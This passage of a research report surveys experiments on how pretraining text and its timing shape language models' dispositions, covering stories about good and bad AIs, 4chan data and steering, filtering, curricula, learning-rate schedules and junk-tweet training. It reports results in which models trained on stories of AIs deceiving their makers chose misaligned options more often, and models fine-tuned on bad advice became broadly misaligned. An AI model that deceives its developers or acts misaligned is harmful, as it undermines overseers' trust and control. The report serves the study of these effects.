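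The very-end version doesn't separate the effect of timing from that of concentration, because stories made up half of the text in its final stage. The midtraining version is more informative because it used the same midtraining text, including the 1% of stories, as the version with stories throughout. The only planned difference was that the other model had also been trained on 5 billion tokens of such stories in pretraining. The model with those extra bad stories made misaligned choices 51% of the time, compared with 67% for the model without them. Taken at face value, early training on bad stories made the model less responsive to bad stories later. This result again rests on single training runs, and early text isn't always the weaker influence. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that safety material helped most when it started early.

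The archive's share of the whole corpus is therefore a poor guide to risk. Putting grim text equal to 0.09% of the corpus into the last stage of training may change a model more than spreading 1% across all of training.

### What survived post-training

Post-training narrowed the differences but didn't remove them. The model with good stories throughout chose the misaligned option 13% of the time, and the one with good stories at the very end chose it 15% of the time. With a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, both scored about 9%, while the baseline scored 34%. These results are the basis for the claim that a small amount of good stories late in training can nearly match eleven times as much spread throughout. Good stories in midtraining alone did less well, at 24% without the instruction and 14% with it.

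These figures are less impressive when compared with a model trained elsewhere. Tice and colleagues ran the same test on OLMo 3 7B, a finished model of similar size trained without their stories, and it chose the misaligned option 15% of the time. Their own post-training suited the test poorly because its safety examples were mostly about refusing dangerous or abusive requests and rarely about deception or power-seeking. It even increased how often the model with good stories chose the misaligned option, from 9% to 13%. More thorough post-training might have closed more of the gap.

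The effects that remained after post-training were fairly stable. When the researchers trained the finished models further on about 730 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions, the rates mostly stayed the same. But after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all four models gave broadly misaligned answers, and the good stories offered no clear protection.

The personality results are more relevant to outlook toward humanity. On the TRAIT questionnaire, the base model trained with good stories scored lower on Machiavellianism and psychopathy than both the baseline and the model trained with bad stories. The filtered model scored higher than the baseline, probably because its answers were closer to random rather than because its traits were darker. It seems to have learned little about how an AI would answer, and random answers on TRAIT are dark half the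 time.

Most of these differences disappeared in post-training. Psychopathy looked somewhat higher in the baseline and the model with bad stories, but Tice and colleagues call that result inconclusive. Agreeableness and the other Big Five traits hardly differed even between the base models. So documents that changed a third of the model's choices about AI conduct had almost no lasting effect on its general personality. If text about people works the same way, an archive could change a model's answers about massacres without changing how it treats users. However, the questionnaire included a statement that the models were AIs, so it measured their predictions of how an AI would behave, not their attitudes toward people.

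Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that documents about a model's intended values can change which values it picks up from the same fine-tuning. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, then tried to break this effect in models of up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a job in which the model assigns ships to trade routes, and wrote 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules even when it costs money. They trained the model on these documents, then on 8,192 examples of the job in which the charter and the highest profit led to the same choice. When the two later led to different choices, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

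The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples with ones in which the dispatcher breaks the charter for profit. The rate fell from 90% to 13%, but in conversation the model still described the charter accurately and endorsed it about as often as before.

The charter was fictional, and the model had no other reason to act on it, so the result may understate how firmly a real disposition holds. But it suggests that earlier training text matters mainly on questions that later training doesn't settle. Assistant training contains many examples of treating users decently, and these would probably outweigh an archive's influence on how the model treats them. It is less likely to contain examples about whether strangers keep their promises or how probable another genocide is, so grim forecasts on those subjects could persist even if hostile behaviour didn't.

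The most surprising result in the table is for the model trained on text about bad AIs throughout pretraining. Before post-training, it scored 51% and the baseline 45%, but afterwards it scored 8 points lower than the baseline. It also did better than the filtered model, which finished at 31%. On the held-out questions, it scored 19% and the baseline 29%. Training on billions of tokens about AIs that deceive their makers seems to have made the model easier to train not to deceive. Tice and colleagues suggest that the explanation may be the one Li and colleagues had proposed for abusive language.

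### Why exposure can make a trait easier to remove

Li and colleagues trained models with about a billion parameters on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and added 4chan posts at levels of 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25%. They kept the amount of clean text constant, so the 4chan posts didn't replace any of it. They trained each model on a total of 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, and trained every version twice.

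They tested the models on 3,000 prompts from each of two collections. Toxigen contains harmless and hateful statements, with the hateful ones aimed at 13 groups such as ethnic minorities and disabled people. The other, from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), consists of unfinished sentences that tend to make a model produce abuse. An automatic rater scored the models' continuations for toxicity from 0 to 100.

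The researchers also tried several ways of making the models less toxic. They put an instruction in the prompt, trained the models on example conversations, trained them on pairs of better and worse answers, or steered their internal activations away from a "toxic" direction as they generated text.

| Correction | Toxigen, clean text | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean text | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
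|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Example conversations | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Pairs of answers | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

The model whose training data included 4chan was clearly worse than the model trained only on clean text before any correction, but better after each correction method. Its advantage was tiny with example conversations, but training on pairs of answers lowered its score on the second collection from 46.1 to 13.0 and barely changed the clean model's.

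With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% 4chan and rose beyond that, though it stayed below the clean model's level. With training on pairs, 10% and 15% worked about equally well. Li and colleagues don't present 10% as a general rule, and there is no reason to expect the same figure in a model hundreds of times larger.

Steering also damages a model's general ability to predict text, and the damage was greater in the 4chan model. It is therefore fairer to compare strong steering on the clean model with medium steering on the 4chan model, which do about the same damage, than to compare both models under strong steering. In that comparison, the 4chan model has a large advantage on Toxigen, scoring 8.2 against the clean model's 19.8, but no advantage on the other collection, where it scores 14.3 against 13.3.

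The proposed mechanism concerns the way a model stores concepts. A network can represent a concept as a direction in the space of its activations, but it has to store more concepts than that space has dimensions, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept:

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Here *v* is a direction of length one, so the overlap runs from 0 (the directions are independent) to 1 (they lie on the same line). As an invented example, suppose the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.9 with the direction for informal speech. Pushing the model 10 units away from toxicity also moves it 9 units along the direction for informal speech, and it starts to sound stiff or stops making sense. With an overlap of 0.3, the side effect is only 3 units, so the researchers can push the model much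 harder before its writing suffers in these ways.

A concept that is rare in the training text tends to share its direction with more common concepts. The researchers showed this in a toy network that had to store twelve patterns in four dimensions. When one group of patterns was rare, its entanglement was high, and adding more examples of that group lowered its entanglement toward the average.

The evidence from the language models is more modest. Simple classifiers applied to the models' activations recognised toxic text better in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the clean one, by about one percentage point on average. However, the 4chan model also had more components that were especially good at recognising toxic text, and steering uses those components.

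This account would explain why a model trained only on decent text can be hard to correct. The model still produces some abuse, because abuse is partly a recombination of ordinary words, but it has no clear internal marker for abuse that training could suppress. OpenAI's results also fit this account. On every conversation test, the copies trained on text about good or bad AIs did at least as well as the copy trained without such text.

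This account only partly explains the surprising result in the study by Tice and colleagues. If exposure only gave post-training a clearer target, bad stories placed late should also have helped, but those models finished at 45% and 46%, well above the baseline. The model with bad stories throughout had also begun to improve during midtraining, before post-training and while it was still training on the same share of bad stories. The researchers looked for an obvious mistake in their set-up and found none. Early exposure may have an effect that late exposure doesn't, or the result may be a fluke of one training run.

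This experiment is closer to the question of grim history than the stories about AIs are, because 4chan posts are about people and much of Toxigen measures contempt for groups of people. It shows that a larger share of contemptuous text makes a base model's writing about people more contemptuous. However, word matching could explain this result. A prompt that contains a hateful statement looks like a 4chan thread, and a model trained on many such threads will continue it in the same way. The scores don't measure how the same model would judge a loan applicant. The automatic rater also detects rude and abusive language, so it would probably miss a calm paragraph arguing that people are worthless.

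The corrections also require developers to know what to correct. Developers have large collections of toxic and harmless sentences, and they routinely train models to avoid abuse. No comparable collection exists for undue cynicism about people, and a developer who doesn't test for it has no reason to train against it. A model might therefore learn a clear representation of human treachery from the archive and still remain cynical, because nobody used that representation to correct it.

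### The case for and against filtering

If dark text makes base models worse, the obvious response is to remove it, and filtering has worked well for dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents with terms related to biological threats, about 8% of the pretraining documents, and trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The filtered models had much less knowledge of the subject and were no worse at unrelated tasks. They also resisted as many as 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the missing material, though they could still use such information when it appeared in the prompt. The project's unfiltered model later became the starting point for the baseline of Tice and colleagues.

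Some evidence also suggests that later training on clean text doesn't fully undo the effects of earlier training on toxic text. In the experiments of *RealToxicityPrompts*, further training on non-toxic text made a model's unprompted output less abusive, but the right prompt could still elicit abuse. Developers still filter pretraining text. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers filtered its pretraining text for harmful content, including sexual material and personal data. This kind of filter doesn't target writing about history.

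Filtering has worse results when the goal is to change how a model behaves. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rated web text for safety and trained one model only on the text with the safest rating. They then gave it safety training, fine-tuned it on maths problems, and tested it with harmful requests. The requests succeeded 43.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for a model trained on all the text. The gap is small, but the filter was meant to lower the rate. The researchers think the model failed to learn how to respond to harmful material because it had never been exposed to any. Adding versions of unsafe text rewritten to explain its context lowered the rate to 33.6%.

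*No Safe Dose* (2026) describes a similar limit in models that generate images. After researchers removed every training image that an automatic judge classified as unsafe, the rate of unsafe output was still 16.6%. Requiring four judges to approve each image lowered it only to 13.6%. Fine-tuning on images that all four judges classified as safe then raised the rate in every version of the model. Image generators have no outlook toward humanity, but the experiment shows that a model can produce a kind of content that its makers tried hard to keep out of its training data.

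In the study by Tice and colleagues, filtering helped on its own but added little once the good stories were included. Filtering and the good stories together brought the base model to 4%, compared with 9% for the good stories alone, but most of that difference disappeared after post-training. The researchers concluded that the gain didn't justify the effort of filtering or the risk of losing useful text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) raises a related concern about capability, because filters shrink the supply of text just as large training runs need more of it.

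Developers could instead keep the bad examples and teach the model which context they belong to. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of documents about AIs that misbehave only in a specially marked testing mode. They then fine-tuned it on risky advice under that mark. When they removed the mark, the model misbehaved on 17% of broader tests, compared with 41% for a model that had the same fine-tuning and the same words in its instructions but hadn't been trained on the documents. The method didn't work reliably in models of 30 and 550 billion parameters. Simply telling the model during fine-tuning that it is supposed to give harmful advice worked about as well or better.

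Filtering may work better on specific knowledge than on general dispositions, which would reconcile these findings. A model can't easily reconstruct a laboratory procedure from text that never mentions it. But it can learn contempt for people from insults, arguments and villains' speeches all over the corpus, and no filter will catch them all. Developers mostly want to keep knowledge of grim history. A model that has never read about the Srebrenica massacre can't correct a user who denies that it happened. Deleting the historical texts would reliably remove that knowledge, but it would remove contempt only to the extent that the model learned it from those texts.

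## Experiments that vary the order of training data

Developers who keep grim history in the corpus still choose when the model trains on it. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, stories about bad AIs shifted base models more when they came late in training than when they were spread throughout it, so timing could matter for the massacre archive too. Researchers have reordered many other kinds of text, and the effect of a document's position depends heavily on how they set up the training run and what they measure afterwards.

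### Curriculum learning

Curriculum learning means deliberately choosing the order of training examples. In 2009, Bengio, Louradour and colleagues argued for starting a model on easy examples and moving on to harder ones. The idea has had less influence on language models. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues suggest that this is because difficulty is hard to measure and the experiments need so much computing power.

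Recent work finds that order can matter. For *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025), Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues trained over 200 models on up to 100 billion tokens, using six measures of difficulty to sort the text. Sorting can also act as a filter, because a run that stops early never reaches the hardest documents. To check for this, they shuffled the text that three of the sorted runs had used up to their best point, then trained on it again. The shuffled versions beat ordinary random training, but the sorted versions were still better. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) sorted small datasets by the estimated influence of each example on the model. This beat random order by up to 12.4 percentage points with one type of model and up to 4.6 with another.

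Differences between training orders may shrink in larger models. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared random order with three orderings by linguistic difficulty and found that the models went through the same phases of learning each time. Random order made training less stable in the smaller models, but the gap narrowed with size. Sorting by difficulty also changed which sources came first, so the experiment can't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of source order. Sorting the archive from simple to complex would raise the same problem, because it would probably put newspaper reports before scholarly histories, so framing would vary along with difficulty.

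All three studies measure how well a model predicts text or answers benchmark questions, or how stably it trains. They give reason to expect that order affects learning, but they don't show whether a different order would make a model kinder or more cynical.

### A toy example

A toy example with invented numbers shows how order can have an effect. Suppose a model's outlook is a single number *x*, which starts at 0 and can range from −1 (grim) to +1 (benign). Each document has a value *d* of either +1 or −1, and training on it moves the number a fraction η of the way toward that value:

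$$x_{\text{new}} = x_{\text{old}} + \eta\,(d - x_{\text{old}})$$

With η fixed at 5%, fifty benign documents raise the number from 0 to 0.92, and fifty grim ones then lower it to −0.85. In the reverse order, the same hundred documents leave it at +0.85. The order matters because each new document reduces the weight of all the earlier ones by 5%, so the last document counts about 160 times as much as the first. The ideal reasoner in the earlier worked example reached the same odds in either order because every document kept its full weight.

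Developers usually lower the step size, which they call the learning rate, toward zero by the end of training to reduce random noise in the final model. The last column of the table shows what happens if the step falls evenly from 5% for the first document to 0.05% for the last.

| Order of the hundred documents | Fixed step of 5% | Falling step |
|---|---|---|
| 50 benign, then 50 grim | −0.85 | −0.03 |
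| 50 grim, then 50 benign | +0.85 | +0.03 |
| Alternating, benign first | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| 30 benign, 50 grim, 20 benign | +0.33 | −0.31 |

With the falling step, the order of the two halves hardly matters. Late documents have little text after them to reduce their weight, but each one moves the number very little. The 56th document has the most influence, and the first has about eight times as much influence as the last. Grim text in the middle now has the strongest effect, although the same placement left the number clearly positive when the step was fixed. The near-perfect cancellation in the first two rows is a coincidence of the numbers used here. A larger starting step would again give late documents more influence than early ones, and a smaller one would do the opposite.

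### How the learning rate changes the weight of late text

Real training follows a similar formula. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, build on the fact that AdamW, the usual training algorithm for language models, makes the final model a weighted average of all the updates during training. The weight of update *i* out of *T* is

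$$c_i = \eta_i \lambda \prod_{j=i+1}^{T} (1 - \eta_j \lambda)$$

where η is the learning rate at each step and λ is weight decay, a setting that slightly shrinks the model's parameters at every step. This is also the formula for a document's weight in the toy example, with ηλ in place of the 5%.

To test this, the researchers measured how well finished models predicted each batch of their own training text, in the original order. A model that has retained more from a batch predicts it better. For one model with 610 million parameters, they cut the learning rate to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of training, and the model retained the most from text shortly before the cut. They then trained ten more versions, each with 5 billion tokens of code-heavy text in a different tenth of the run. The version trained on that text just before the cut predicted code best.

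When the learning rate fell steadily to zero, the best-retained text came slightly before the end. *Straight to Zero* (2025) found the same, and also that models fitted the last part of their text too closely if the rate stayed constant or fell only to a tenth of its peak. But the formula overstates the influence of early text, because an early update suits the model as it was then and becomes less useful as the rest of the model changes. Bergsma and colleagues had to add a correction for this.

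A falling learning rate can also remove most of the benefit of a good order. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, sorted 30 billion tokens of web text from lower to higher quality. With a constant learning rate, a model trained on the sorted text predicted high-quality text much better than one trained on shuffled text. With a falling rate, most of that advantage disappeared, and average benchmark scores were 50.3% for the sorted text and 50.6% for the shuffled text. The score for the sorted text rose to just under 51% when the researchers kept the rate constant and averaged the last six saved copies of the model.

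*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) tested how data order interacts with the learning rate in more than 250 runs. The models all saw the same amount of mathematical text, but at different times. When the learning rate fell throughout this stage of training, mixing the maths in earlier worked better than saving it for the end. When the rate stayed constant, saving it all for the end worked best. The best results overall came from keeping the rate high for some time after introducing the maths and lowering it only near the end. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar pattern. More curated text in the last 10% of training helped when the learning rate stayed flat and then dropped, but slightly lowered the score when the rate declined smoothly.

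So late text doesn't always have more influence. Two developers could add the massacre archive at the same point in training and get different results because their learning rates differ. The large effect of late stories in the study by Tice and colleagues may also depend partly on their learning rate schedule. A fine-tuning run has its own schedule, so it is an imperfect guide to the effect of text near the end of pretraining.

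### What later training leaves in place

The toy example treats everything the model learns as one number. A real model has many features, and training on later text mainly changes the features relevant to that text. The mathematical model in *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* separates features that are relevant to both kinds of text from those relevant to only one. If the archive strengthened a feature for contempt toward an ethnic group, a billion tokens of recipes and software manuals would do little to weaken it, however pleasant their tone. Text in which members of that group behave like anyone else would be more likely to weaken it.

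*Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that models could train on the same text more times before their predictions got worse if the learning rate stayed high for longer. This may be because a low rate lets the model fit the quirks of each repeated document. A model that trains on a small archive many times at the end of training, when the rate is low, might therefore be more likely to memorise passages than to learn a general lesson.

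Post-training comes after all of this. In the fixed-step version of the toy example, twenty more benign documents would move the number from −0.85 to +0.34. Actual post-training has a less uniform effect, as the charter experiment by Baines and colleagues suggested. It mainly affects the topics its examples cover.

Experiments on memorisation show the strongest recency effect. In *Hubble* (2025), Wei, Godbole and colleagues inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training text of models with a billion parameters. When they inserted this material only in the first quarter of training, the final model had not memorised it. When they inserted it only in the last quarter, the model had memorised more of it than when they spread it throughout training. Memorisation also weakened when the same material made up a smaller share of a larger corpus.

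Other experiments seem to show the opposite. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) divided a fixed amount of music data between pretraining and a later stage devoted to music, then fine-tuned the models on chemistry. Models that saw more of the music data in pretraining did worse on music right after the music stage, but better after the chemistry fine-tuning. They retained the most when both stages included some music. In a related experiment where the total amount of music data wasn't fixed, models with and without early exposure performed almost equally well before the chemistry training and differed clearly only after it. If attitudes behave the same way, a test right after training on the archive could miss how long its influence will last.

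*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) likewise found that mixing a specialised dataset into pretraining, before fine-tuning on it, led to better results than fine-tuning alone. The models also forgot less of their general knowledge. However, introducing the specialised dataset later in pretraining worked better when it was small.

Differences in what "early" means help reconcile these results. Feng and colleagues and *The Finetuner's Fallacy* mostly compare text spread through pretraining with text saved for the end. Wei and colleagues also tested text that appears early and then stops, and their models failed to memorise it. Continued exposure could therefore explain much of the apparent benefit of starting early. Wei and colleagues also measured recall of particular passages and facts, whereas the music experiments measured how well a model predicts a whole type of text. A model might forget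 every document in the archive and still retain a general expectation about people.

Early text can also interfere with later learning, an effect that Harwani and Zheng (2026) call primacy bias in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*. They trained language models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters on code, mathematics, German or Finnish for the first half of training and mostly on English for the second. These models ended up worse at English than models trained on English from the start. The comparison isn't entirely fair because the latter also trained on more English, although the researchers consider each half long enough for learning to level off. In small image classifiers, where the first phase used randomly labelled images, the harm almost disappeared as the networks grew. These results are at most weak evidence that a very large model would have trouble learning about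 kindness after early training on text about atrocities.

### When to introduce reframed harmful text

*From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) suggests teaching a model in roughly the order one might teach a child. In its example, training starts with simple definitions of honesty, moves on to historical examples of corruption and its consequences, and ends with difficult ethical dilemmas. It is a position paper with no experiment, so it doesn't show that this order is better than any other.

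Sam and colleagues tested the effect of timing by training models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They started with web text rated safe and added reframed harmful text from the beginning, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. Much of the added text was harmful web pages that another model had rewritten to keep the useful information and explain why the behaviour was dangerous or wrong. It also included examples of refusing harmful requests and, in one set of models, a special marker inside harmful documents.

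The researchers tested whether the models would go along with harmful requests as base models, after instruction training, and after further fine-tuning on school mathematics. With ordinary text generation, starting at 20% or 60% often gave the safest behaviour. The base model trained only on safe text was the least safe, which fits what Maini and colleagues found when they filtered their training text. After the maths fine-tuning, starting at 20% worked best.

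Starting at the very beginning had a narrower benefit, which appeared when the researchers used a generation method that discards drafts the model is likely to mark as harmful. A start at 0% also made it easiest for a simple classifier to tell safe text from harmful text using the model's activations. The difference was small without the special markers and larger with them. So the model that best distinguished harmful text internally wasn't the one that behaved best in ordinary use. If the same is true of grim history, a model could represent cruelty clearly and still have a poor outlook toward people.

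Sam and colleagues compare their approach to human education, in which children often learn language and arithmetic before they learn about wars and tragedies. This comparison helped motivate the experiment but isn't one of its results. A school history lesson about a war differs from the reframed text, much of which explains why someone shouldn't do something. The experiment measured responses to harmful requests, which could improve without any change in the model's trust in strangers.

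Timing is also confounded with amount, because a model that starts on reframed text 60% of the way through training gets much less of it than one that starts at the beginning. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that more of the text didn't consistently make the models safer, so timing must matter beyond the total amount. Their reply rules out a simple rule that more is better, but not an ideal amount somewhere in the middle, which is what Li and colleagues found for 4chan posts when they used steering. The results therefore can't separate an effect of timing from an effect of amount, but an experiment with the same total at every starting point could.

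*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* compares models that saw the same moral commentary at different points in training. The researchers had another model write short first-person moral reflections on about 10% of the pretraining documents. The annotated text was half harmful and half benign. One model with 3 billion parameters trained on the reflections throughout 500 billion tokens of pretraining, and another trained on the same reflections only in the final stage. Both models then had the same post-training.

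The model with reflections from the start chose the risky option in moral dilemmas less often, by about 19 percentage points. In one of these dilemmas, an AI discovers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and must decide whether to report them. The early model's choices favoured truthfulness and justice most, whereas those of the late model and of models trained without reflections favoured learning and creativity. Further training on chemistry weakened the early model's advantage but didn't remove it. The late model resisted attempts to elicit harmful answers at least as well as the early model did.

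Changing when a model sees the same text can therefore affect some outcomes differently from others. Refusal seems to benefit from recent examples, and broader values from longer exposure. This might also explain why late stories about good AIs worked so well for Tice and colleagues, since the stories closely resembled their test questions, while the reflections were not written to address the dilemmas. However, the gap between early and late reflections was only about 4 points in a smaller model trained on 100 billion tokens, so small experiments may not reliably detect the effect of timing.

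This is the best available reason to think that early and repeated framing of an archive of atrocities could affect a model's general dispositions. But it concerns an AI's own choices, and all the reflections were meant to teach good values. The researchers didn't train a model on contemptuous reflections or test what the models think of people.

### Traces of training order inside the model

A model can also retain information about when it learned something. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned the small model Llama 3.2 1B in six consecutive stages. Each stage used questions and answers about a different group of famous people, covering facts such as when and where they were born. The researchers replaced the names with invented ones so that the model couldn't use what it already knew. They then asked new questions about these people and averaged the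 model's activations separately for each stage's group. In a two-dimensional projection, the six averages lay along a nearly straight line in the order of training.

A simple classifier could tell people from the first stage apart from people in the last stage about 90% of the time, including people it had not been trained on. Repeating an earlier stage at the end moved that stage's average to the "most recent" end of the line. After thirty more passes through all the data in shuffled order, the classifier was still right about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The trace was surprisingly persistent, given that a single shuffled pass in the fixed-step toy example would reduce the influence of the original order to less than 1%.

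The training text consisted of biographical facts, and no stage was kinder or grimmer than another, so the experiment doesn't show that order affects attitudes. The researchers also tested whether the model's activations contain information about recency, which is different from whether the model uses that information in its answers. The model could name the stage in which it learned about a person with about 80% accuracy, but only after the researchers trained it to do so.

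If a model trained on the massacre archive last, its activations would probably mark the events as recent. This might or might not change how much weight the model gives the archive's claims about people relative to older claims. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model on conflicting claims about whether strangers keep their promises, training a second copy on the same claims in the opposite order, and comparing how much money each copy sends in a trust game.

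## Models trained on social media posts or on texts from past centuries

Nobody wrote tweets, old newspapers or the documents in a massacre archive to teach a language model anything. In that respect, experiments on such text are more relevant to this report's question than experiments on invented stories about AI, but their results are harder to interpret. Real texts differ in length, subject, tone and period at once, and any of these differences could explain a change in the model.

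### Popular posts and personality scores

Xing and colleagues took four finished models, Llama 3 8B and three smaller ones from the Qwen family, and continued pretraining them on Twitter posts. In the main version of the experiment, a post counted as junk if it had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. The control posts had more than 100 tokens and no reactions. This rule was not based on how grim a post was, so junk could include a short, popular joke about a cat, while the control posts could include a long, bitter complaint that nobody answered.

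The researchers mixed the two kinds at five ratios, with about 1.2 million tokens in each mixture, or roughly nine books of 100,000 words. They then trained each model for three passes over its mixture, followed by a short round of instruction training. The table shows Llama's scores on the TRAIT questionnaire, where 0 means the model never chose an answer typical of the trait and 100 means it always did.

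| Trait | Before the posts | No junk | 20% junk | 50% junk | 80% junk | All junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 39.3 | 29.4 | 74.1 | 75.7 |
| Machiavellianism | 17.8 | 23.7 | 23.0 | 31.0 | 35.4 | 33.0 |
| Narcissism | 33.5 | 21.9 | 21.8 | 24.0 | 28.3 | 47.0 |
| Agreeableness | 75.6 | 75.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 | 66.8 | 64.3 |

Training only on long, unpopular posts, with no junk, raised the psychopathy score from 2.2 to 39.7, which is about half of the rise to 75.7 seen with junk. Instruction training can't explain this increase, because the original model had the same instruction training before the test.

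The rest of the row doesn't fit a simple dose-response relationship either. Replacing a fifth of the control posts with junk didn't change the score, and replacing half of them lowered it by ten points. The score then rose by 45 points when the share of junk went from 50% to 80%. There could be a threshold in that range, but Xing and colleagues report only one personality score for each mixture, so we can't tell how much the score would change if they trained on the same mixture again.

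The agreeableness scores are less striking but more convincing. Training on control posts did not change agreeableness, while each increase in junk lowered it a little further, by 11 points in total. Agreeableness is also more closely related to outlook toward humanity, since trust is one of its facets.

Of the other three models, all from the Qwen family, only the smallest had a noticeably higher psychopathy score after junk posts (12.2) than after control posts (4.4). Qwen2.5 7B never scored above 2.6 with any mixture. Qwen3 4B started at 21.5 and fell to about 1 after the control posts and 2 after the junk, so both kinds of tweets apparently lowered its score. The score of 75.7 therefore applies to only one model. Agreeableness was lower after junk than after control posts in all four models, but by only 2 to 3 points in the three Qwen models.

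One possible explanation for why Llama looked more psychopathic after training on dull, unpopular tweets is that post-training may have kept its original score low, and further training on almost any text weakens that effect. Llama's safety scores are consistent with this. Its risk score on a set of harmful requests was 61 originally, 68 after training on the control tweets, 75 after training on ordinary web pages instead of tweets, and 89 after training on the junk tweets. The researchers don't give personality scores for the web-page version, so it's unclear whether the first 37-point rise in psychopathy had anything to do with Twitter.

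The training may also have damaged the model's ability to read the questions. The junk version often skipped its reasoning on science questions and answered 57% correctly, compared with 72% for the control version. But random answers would pull every trait score toward 50, so they could not produce a 75.7 or explain why narcissism moved away from 50 after the control posts.

### Negative tone and insults

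In a second version, Xing and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini sort the posts by content. Junk now meant conspiracy theories, exaggerated claims, clickbait and showing off, and the control posts were factual or thoughtful. The researchers also used automatic classifiers to score the tone of 5,000 posts from each of the four sets on a scale from 0 to 1. These scores allow a rough test of the tone account, because if it is right, grimmer posts should have produced a darker model.

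| Posts | Negative tone | Toxicity | Llama's psychopathy | Llama's agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and unpopular | 0.058 | 0.031 | 39.7 | 75.3 |
| Short and popular | 0.175 | 0.052 | 75.7 | 64.3 |
| Shallow or attention-grabbing | 0.199 | 0.054 | 46.1 | 82.0 |
| Factual or thoughtful | 0.254 | 0.017 | 25.8 | 70.6 |

The thoughtful posts had the most negative tone of the four sets, mainly because some were long political commentaries, but they produced the lowest psychopathy score. Toxicity, which covers insults and abuse, tracks the psychopathy scores better than negative tone does. Toxicity doesn't track agreeableness, which was highest after training on the most toxic set.

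Four sets of posts and one model are too few to settle the matter, and Xing and colleagues offer tone and toxicity only as possible explanations. Still, the pattern doesn't support the idea that text darkens a model just by being bleak. If the pattern holds, a sober chronicle of a massacre, even if it is sadder to read, should do less harm than a perpetrator's account full of abusive language.

The damage was hard to undo. The researchers gave the all-junk version of Llama up to 50,000 instruction examples, with almost five times as many tokens as the junk. It still scored 17 points below the original model on science questions with reasoning, and did similarly badly on harmful requests. They don't report whether its personality recovered.

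For the massacre archive, the most useful part of this study is its control group. Training Llama on ignored tweets raised its psychopathy score from 2 to 40, so the same rise after training on the archive would not be strong evidence that atrocities corrupt a model. A fair comparison would need documents of the same age, length and format on another subject, such as harvests or canal traffic, and at least one more model family.

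### Building a model from old text

Researchers train period models from scratch, using only text written before a certain date. Accounts of war, slavery and persecution are therefore a normal part of the training data, and they include the judgements of the people who wrote them.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also trained a "modern twin" on present-day web text, using the same architecture and amount of computation. *A Language Model from 1913* describes a model about half that size, trained on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. The text comes almost entirely from digitised books, with small additions such as parliamentary debates and trials at the Old Bailey in London.

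Szymon Kocur trained the Polish models of *Wieszcz-XIX* alone, spending about $104. They are tiny, with at most 349 million parameters, and learned from 3.1 billion words printed between 1800 and 1918. Most of the text came from newspapers and magazines, and four-fifths of the whole corpus came from the digital collection of one library in Kraków.

Keeping modern text out of the training data is difficult because old books carry modern introductions and library stamps, and catalogues give wrong dates. Talkie picked up facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the division of Germany after the Second World War, despite a filter meant to remove such text. The Polish models seem to have absorbed less modern text. Kocur asked the largest one when the Berlin Wall fell, and it gave the year 1896 and described a building collapse that killed a crown prince.

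Modern influences can also enter during post-training. Levine and colleagues first taught talkie to converse using examples drawn from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and collections of fables. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers, and finally trained it on conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. After this process, an earlier version answered in listicles. If the finished talkie turned out to be kind and trusting, Claude or the etiquette manuals could be the cause.

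The developers of the 1913 model tried harder to avoid this. They accepted an example answer only if its words, apart from a short list like "the" and "this", came from a passage of period text. Even so, Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first thousand examples. The Polish models have no post-training and only continue a given text, which makes them the best of the three for isolating the effect of period text, but also the most limited.

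### Prejudice with and without a cue

*Wieszcz-XIX* considers separately whether a prompt can elicit prejudiced text from the model and how often the model produces such text when nothing in the prompt suggests it.

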